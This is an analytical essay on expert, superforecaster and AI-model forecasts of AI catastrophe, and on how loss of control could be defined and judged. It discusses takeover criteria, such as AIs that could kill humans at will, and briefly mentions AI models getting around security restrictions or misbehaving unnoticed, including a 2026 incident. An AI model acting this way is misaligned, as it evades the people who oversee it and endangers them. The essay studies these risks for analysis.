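The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results for a small AI disaster and for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The table combines them with figures from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the post that launched AIRO. In the "slow" scenario for AI progress by 2030, AI is a capable assistant, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

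| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP superforecasters | – | 70% | – |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts | – | 62% | – |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | General public | – | 35% | – |
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | LEAP experts | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe | LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
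| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | LEAP experts | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe | AIRO's AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did. Their low forecasts of extinction in the XPT therefore reflect doubt in 2022 that harm from AI would become enormous, rather than a general reluctance to predict harm from AI.

The smaller disaster also requires very little loss of control. Forecasters most often expected its cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fifty deaths would count as one, however small the economic damage. At AIRO's rate of $220 billion for 100,000 deaths, 50 deaths equal $110 million in damage, less than a tenth of Stix and colleagues' threshold for loss of control.

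The experts' forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. Their estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and their estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times as high. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but not necessarily continued human control.

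These figures should not be treated as updates to the XPT. The XPT's 30 AI experts gave a 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 and LEAP's experts gave 5%, but the panels were different, so the lower figure does not show that anyone became less worried. AIRO's 12.3% is almost the same as the XPT experts' figure, which could easily be a coincidence. AIRO's four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, and its question requires AI to be the "proximate cause" of the deaths, a phrase that judges might interpret more narrowly than the XPT's "cause". An MIT study of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its figures were far higher, but its threshold was looser than FRI's, so they are not evidence that those experts are more worried about the same event.

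LEAP also asked about a loss of power that involves no deaths. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. In this scenario, people lose power to other people who control AI, so a high forecast of disempowerment doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters expect AI to escape control.

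### Who could decide that it had happened

The question about democracies can be settled by an outside source, the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which classifies countries as authoritarian or not. No such index exists for control over AI. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe is precise, but an observer in 2101 could not know whether a collapse would last a million years. No outside source could settle FRI's displacement question, because participants were predicting when they themselves would agree with a statement.

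Greenblatt suggested his own test, under which AIs have taken over if they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He added that the AIs must either not have been intended as humanity's successors or have turned out badly misaligned, so a willing and successful handover would not count. FRI thought this a helpful direction and agreed that the central issue was AI's control of resources and power. The test captures takeover much better than a death count does, but a power that AIs never use may leave no evidence. Judges would have to estimate what the AIs could do, possibly using information the AIs supplied. Gradual disempowerment may also have no clear date. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to tell when it happened.

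Another solution is to let a panel decide the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the AGI question depends on whether more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists. This gives a definite answer, but forecasters are then predicting opinions, which can be mistaken for predicting the event itself. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, despite being certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

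When a panel decides the answer to a question, the original dispute can also affect how it is resolved. One of FRI's 2023 questions was whether anyone would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, as judged by experts chosen by the concerned side. A positive answer would have cut the median concerned forecast from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median skeptic's forecast. On another question, about whether AI models had shown dangerous tendencies, one participant complained that the forecast was almost meaningless without knowing who would judge. A panel on loss of control would have the same difficulty, and its members would also need to be alive and free to say what they thought.

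Precise criteria, on the other hand, can narrowly exclude important events. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

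It is hard to judge whether the July 2026 incident involving an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a loss of control. A death count would not include it. The EU's wording, read literally, might cover it, but under the International AI Safety Report's definition, judges would have to find that people had no clear path to regaining control. To apply Stix and colleagues' categories, judges would have to estimate the damage. It is also unclear whether people have lost control of a model that misbehaves unnoticed if they could stop it as soon as they noticed.

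Smaller questions would be easier to settle. For example, OpenAI's reports on misalignment could help settle whether one of its models got around a security restriction in a given year, or how long staff took to stop it. Forecasters could learn the answers within months. But OpenAI would be supplying the evidence about its own models, and better monitoring could raise the number of reported incidents even if the models behaved no worse. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records would be more reliable.

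## Whether a track record can show whom to trust

The superforecasters put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. They therefore gave probabilities of 99.62% and 97% to AI not causing extinction by then. If it doesn't, dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which measures how strongly the result favours the superforecasters' forecast over the experts'. A reader who began with no preference should then trust the superforecasters' figure at odds of 1.03 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent cases like this one, but humanity's survival to 2100 can be observed only once. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, though hardly anyone would be alive to use that evidence.

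The catastrophe forecasts, 2.13% and 12%, are easier to tell apart. A century without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by about 1.11 to 1, and 28 such centuries would raise the odds to about 20 to 1.

A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show whose forecasts of rare risks to trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates some rare risks by orders of magnitude. The first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. With the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the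 outcome, it would take about a trillion.

These totals assume that the two answer different questions. Tournament participants answer the same ones, so luck affects them alike, and somewhat more than 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, a little over a thousand would be enough. A habit of overstating rare risks is therefore detectable in principle, but the XPT had only 172 questions.

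Old long-range forecasts are little help. In a review of historical forecasts, Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to score, and added that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer exist. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022, all the outcomes were known. Specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

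This is some reason to listen to experts about distant events in their own field. But the samples were small, the forecasters were rushed, and Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that happen in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Nuclear specialists in 1988 also had several earlier nuclear powers to learn from.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain the method FRI used to reward the XPT's distant forecasts. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organiser can pay out within days, even on a question about the next century.

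Karger, Monrad and colleagues use an example to argue that this need not reward people for guessing what is popular. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same number, their best choice is to do it too.

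The mathematical version shows how much depends on that belief. Each forecaster chooses an effort e and a forecast f to maximise:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, C(e) is the cost of effort, α is the forecaster's own concern for the truth, and π is the size of the prize. A larger prize leads to more effort, which gives each forecaster better information about θ. But the model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so effort brings forecasts closer both to the truth and to each other. If the forecasters all share a mistaken assumption about AI, more effort may bring their forecasts closer to each other without bringing them closer to the truth.

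Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups did equally well and beat the control group. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. So the method works about as well over a few weeks as ordinary scoring does. Nobody has shown that it works over decades, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advised researchers in 2022 to treat such measures warily, as an imperfect "silver standard".

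In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. According to Hadshar, the best fifth of the AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. The best fifth of the superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates.

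There are good reasons to doubt that a track record shows whom to trust here. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters predicted experts' views no better than the experts did. They scored higher because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters, who belong to a small community that has discussed forecasts for years. Karger and colleagues report in the journal version that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People often assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most forecasts were low, this habit would lower the scores of worried participants more than those of unworried ones, whatever the true risk.

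A group can also agree on a bad forecast. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who predicted exactly the group's figure would still have earned full marks.

### The forecasts that have come due

By then, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public.

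Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat the trend formula.

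The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened and the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
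| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each of these results favours the experts more strongly than a century without extinction would favour the superforecasters. But language models generally improved faster than expected, and a forecaster who missed that would have missed all four results. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would treat the results as independent. It is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence that favours the experts by perhaps three to one.

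The experts were not better than superforecasters at forecasting technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but only AI progressed quickly. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

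FRI also checked whether accurate forecasters held particular views about long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. But participants' scores were so similar that luck probably determined much of their ranking, so a real connection would be hard to see. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

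The experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to trust them more about when powerful AI will arrive. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about whether such AI will kill people, which depends on the goals AI systems acquire, how governments respond and how hard humanity is to destroy. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters still gave much lower estimates of the risk than the experts did when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, which suggests that they disagree about more than timing.

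### AI progress since 2025

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. A commenter pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, so a single problem changes the score by almost seven points.

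Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panelist, collected many more such cases, including his own mistakes, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
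| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI researchers underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months.

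Todd chose which forecasts to compare and did not score them all by the same rule. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress will also look good when progress is fast. There are exceptions too, such as most forecasters correctly expecting little effect on GDP and employment so far. In FRI's 2023 study, the skeptics also did better than the concerned participants on whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030.

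Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. That pace gives some support to the scenario's account of how quickly AI improves, but almost none to that ending, because forecasters who expect a good outcome could have predicted the same benchmark scores.

### The case against using the numbers

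Narayanan and Kapoor believe that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. Their argument has five main steps:

1. A government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants a probability to guide policy must therefore justify it.
2. Past events cannot justify this one. Car insurers have records of similar drivers, but animal extinctions, industrial accidents and the Industrial Revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
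3. Theory cannot justify it either. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids by counting thousands of small impacts and applying physics, and nobody has a comparable model of AI.
4. Only personal judgment is left, and judgments vary enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of superforecasters put it near zero.
5. A track record cannot show whose judgment to trust. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over, ordinary scores barely detect exaggerated rare risks, and the answers come too late. Reciprocal scoring removes only the delay.

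Evidence since 2024 mostly supports the fifth step, the most relevant one here. The XPT review found no link between accuracy and views on long-run risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the forecasting specialists' do, because domain experts usually perform worse. That no longer looks right for AI, because the experts have been more accurate on AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept as evidence of skill at forecasting more milestones.

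They also argue that the published estimates are probably too high, partly because worry about AI may draw people into AI safety or forecasting. They also think an uncertain forecaster should report the upper end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. This is slightly wrong, because the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That is far above one in a million, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the right figure for calculating expected losses.

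A commenter under the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They answer that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This is a principle about the use of government power, and a reader could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject it. Their doubts about the numbers apply equally when someone cites the superforecasters' 0.38% as a reason not to worry.

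Karger defends publishing the numbers. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. People who hold a hearing about extinction risk assume that the risk is large enough to matter. With explicit figures, others can say whether they are more or less worried than the experts and explain why. He compared this to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

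The comparison has a weakness, since statisticians publish the actual inflation rate and forecasters can learn from their errors. Karger said that both groups in the XPT might be wrong and that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." He also thought policymakers would find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation. His argument is a good one for using probabilities to find out where people disagree, but it doesn't justify multiplying 3% by eight billion lives to decide how much to spend, the use Narayanan and Kapoor most object to. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET brief with the example of the die, Lohn (2026) takes the middle position that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but analysts can express it in ways other than a single probability.

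### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too, and far more of them than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares them with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses short-term questions. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The best AI system came from the company Cassi AI, followed closely by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

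Some ForecastBench questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these as well.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had criticised FRI's presentation of the benchmark a few months earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI, but its complaints are specific. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Many of the questions reward access to data. FRI also tests so many AI systems that one might beat the human score by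 luck. Good Judgment complained that FRI's blog post left out these reservations, which superforecasters had raised.

Good Judgment also wrote that superforecasters still led, especially on market questions, but the July results have made that claim out of date. Those results also weaken the complaint about data-heavy questions. The complaint about the 2024 baseline is still valid. FRI listed the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

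Even if AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters on other questions, that skill may not carry over to the risk estimates that AI models produce for FRI's AIRO dashboard. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' accuracy varies with the type of question, and that giving them recent news helped in some subjects and hurt in others. Sometimes the models gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or strayed from the question's definitions. That last mistake would be especially damaging in forecasts of loss of control, because they depend so much on how the term is defined.

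Conditional forecasts are harder still. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show causation. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, the economy may be worse after opposition victories even though the opposition did nothing to harm it. Similarly, catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where governments impose strict AI rules only because they impose them when AI looks dangerous.

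FRI is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The study will show whether AI can distinguish causes from coincidences in a game, where the rules stay fixed.

AI systems underestimate AI progress too, as people do. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Some experts he consulted doubted that this pattern shows a special problem, and good forecasters do sometimes get unlikely events wrong. But nearly all the misses on AI have been underestimates.

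AI forecasters could help most with rare events. It would take a thousand or more questions to expose a habit of overstating small risks, and an AI system can answer that many. Researchers could ask it about coups, bank failures and dam collapses, and check whether events it rates at one in a thousand happen about that often. A good result would make its small probabilities more believable in general. But the system could learn from a long history of coups and bank failures, and there is no such history of AI takeovers.
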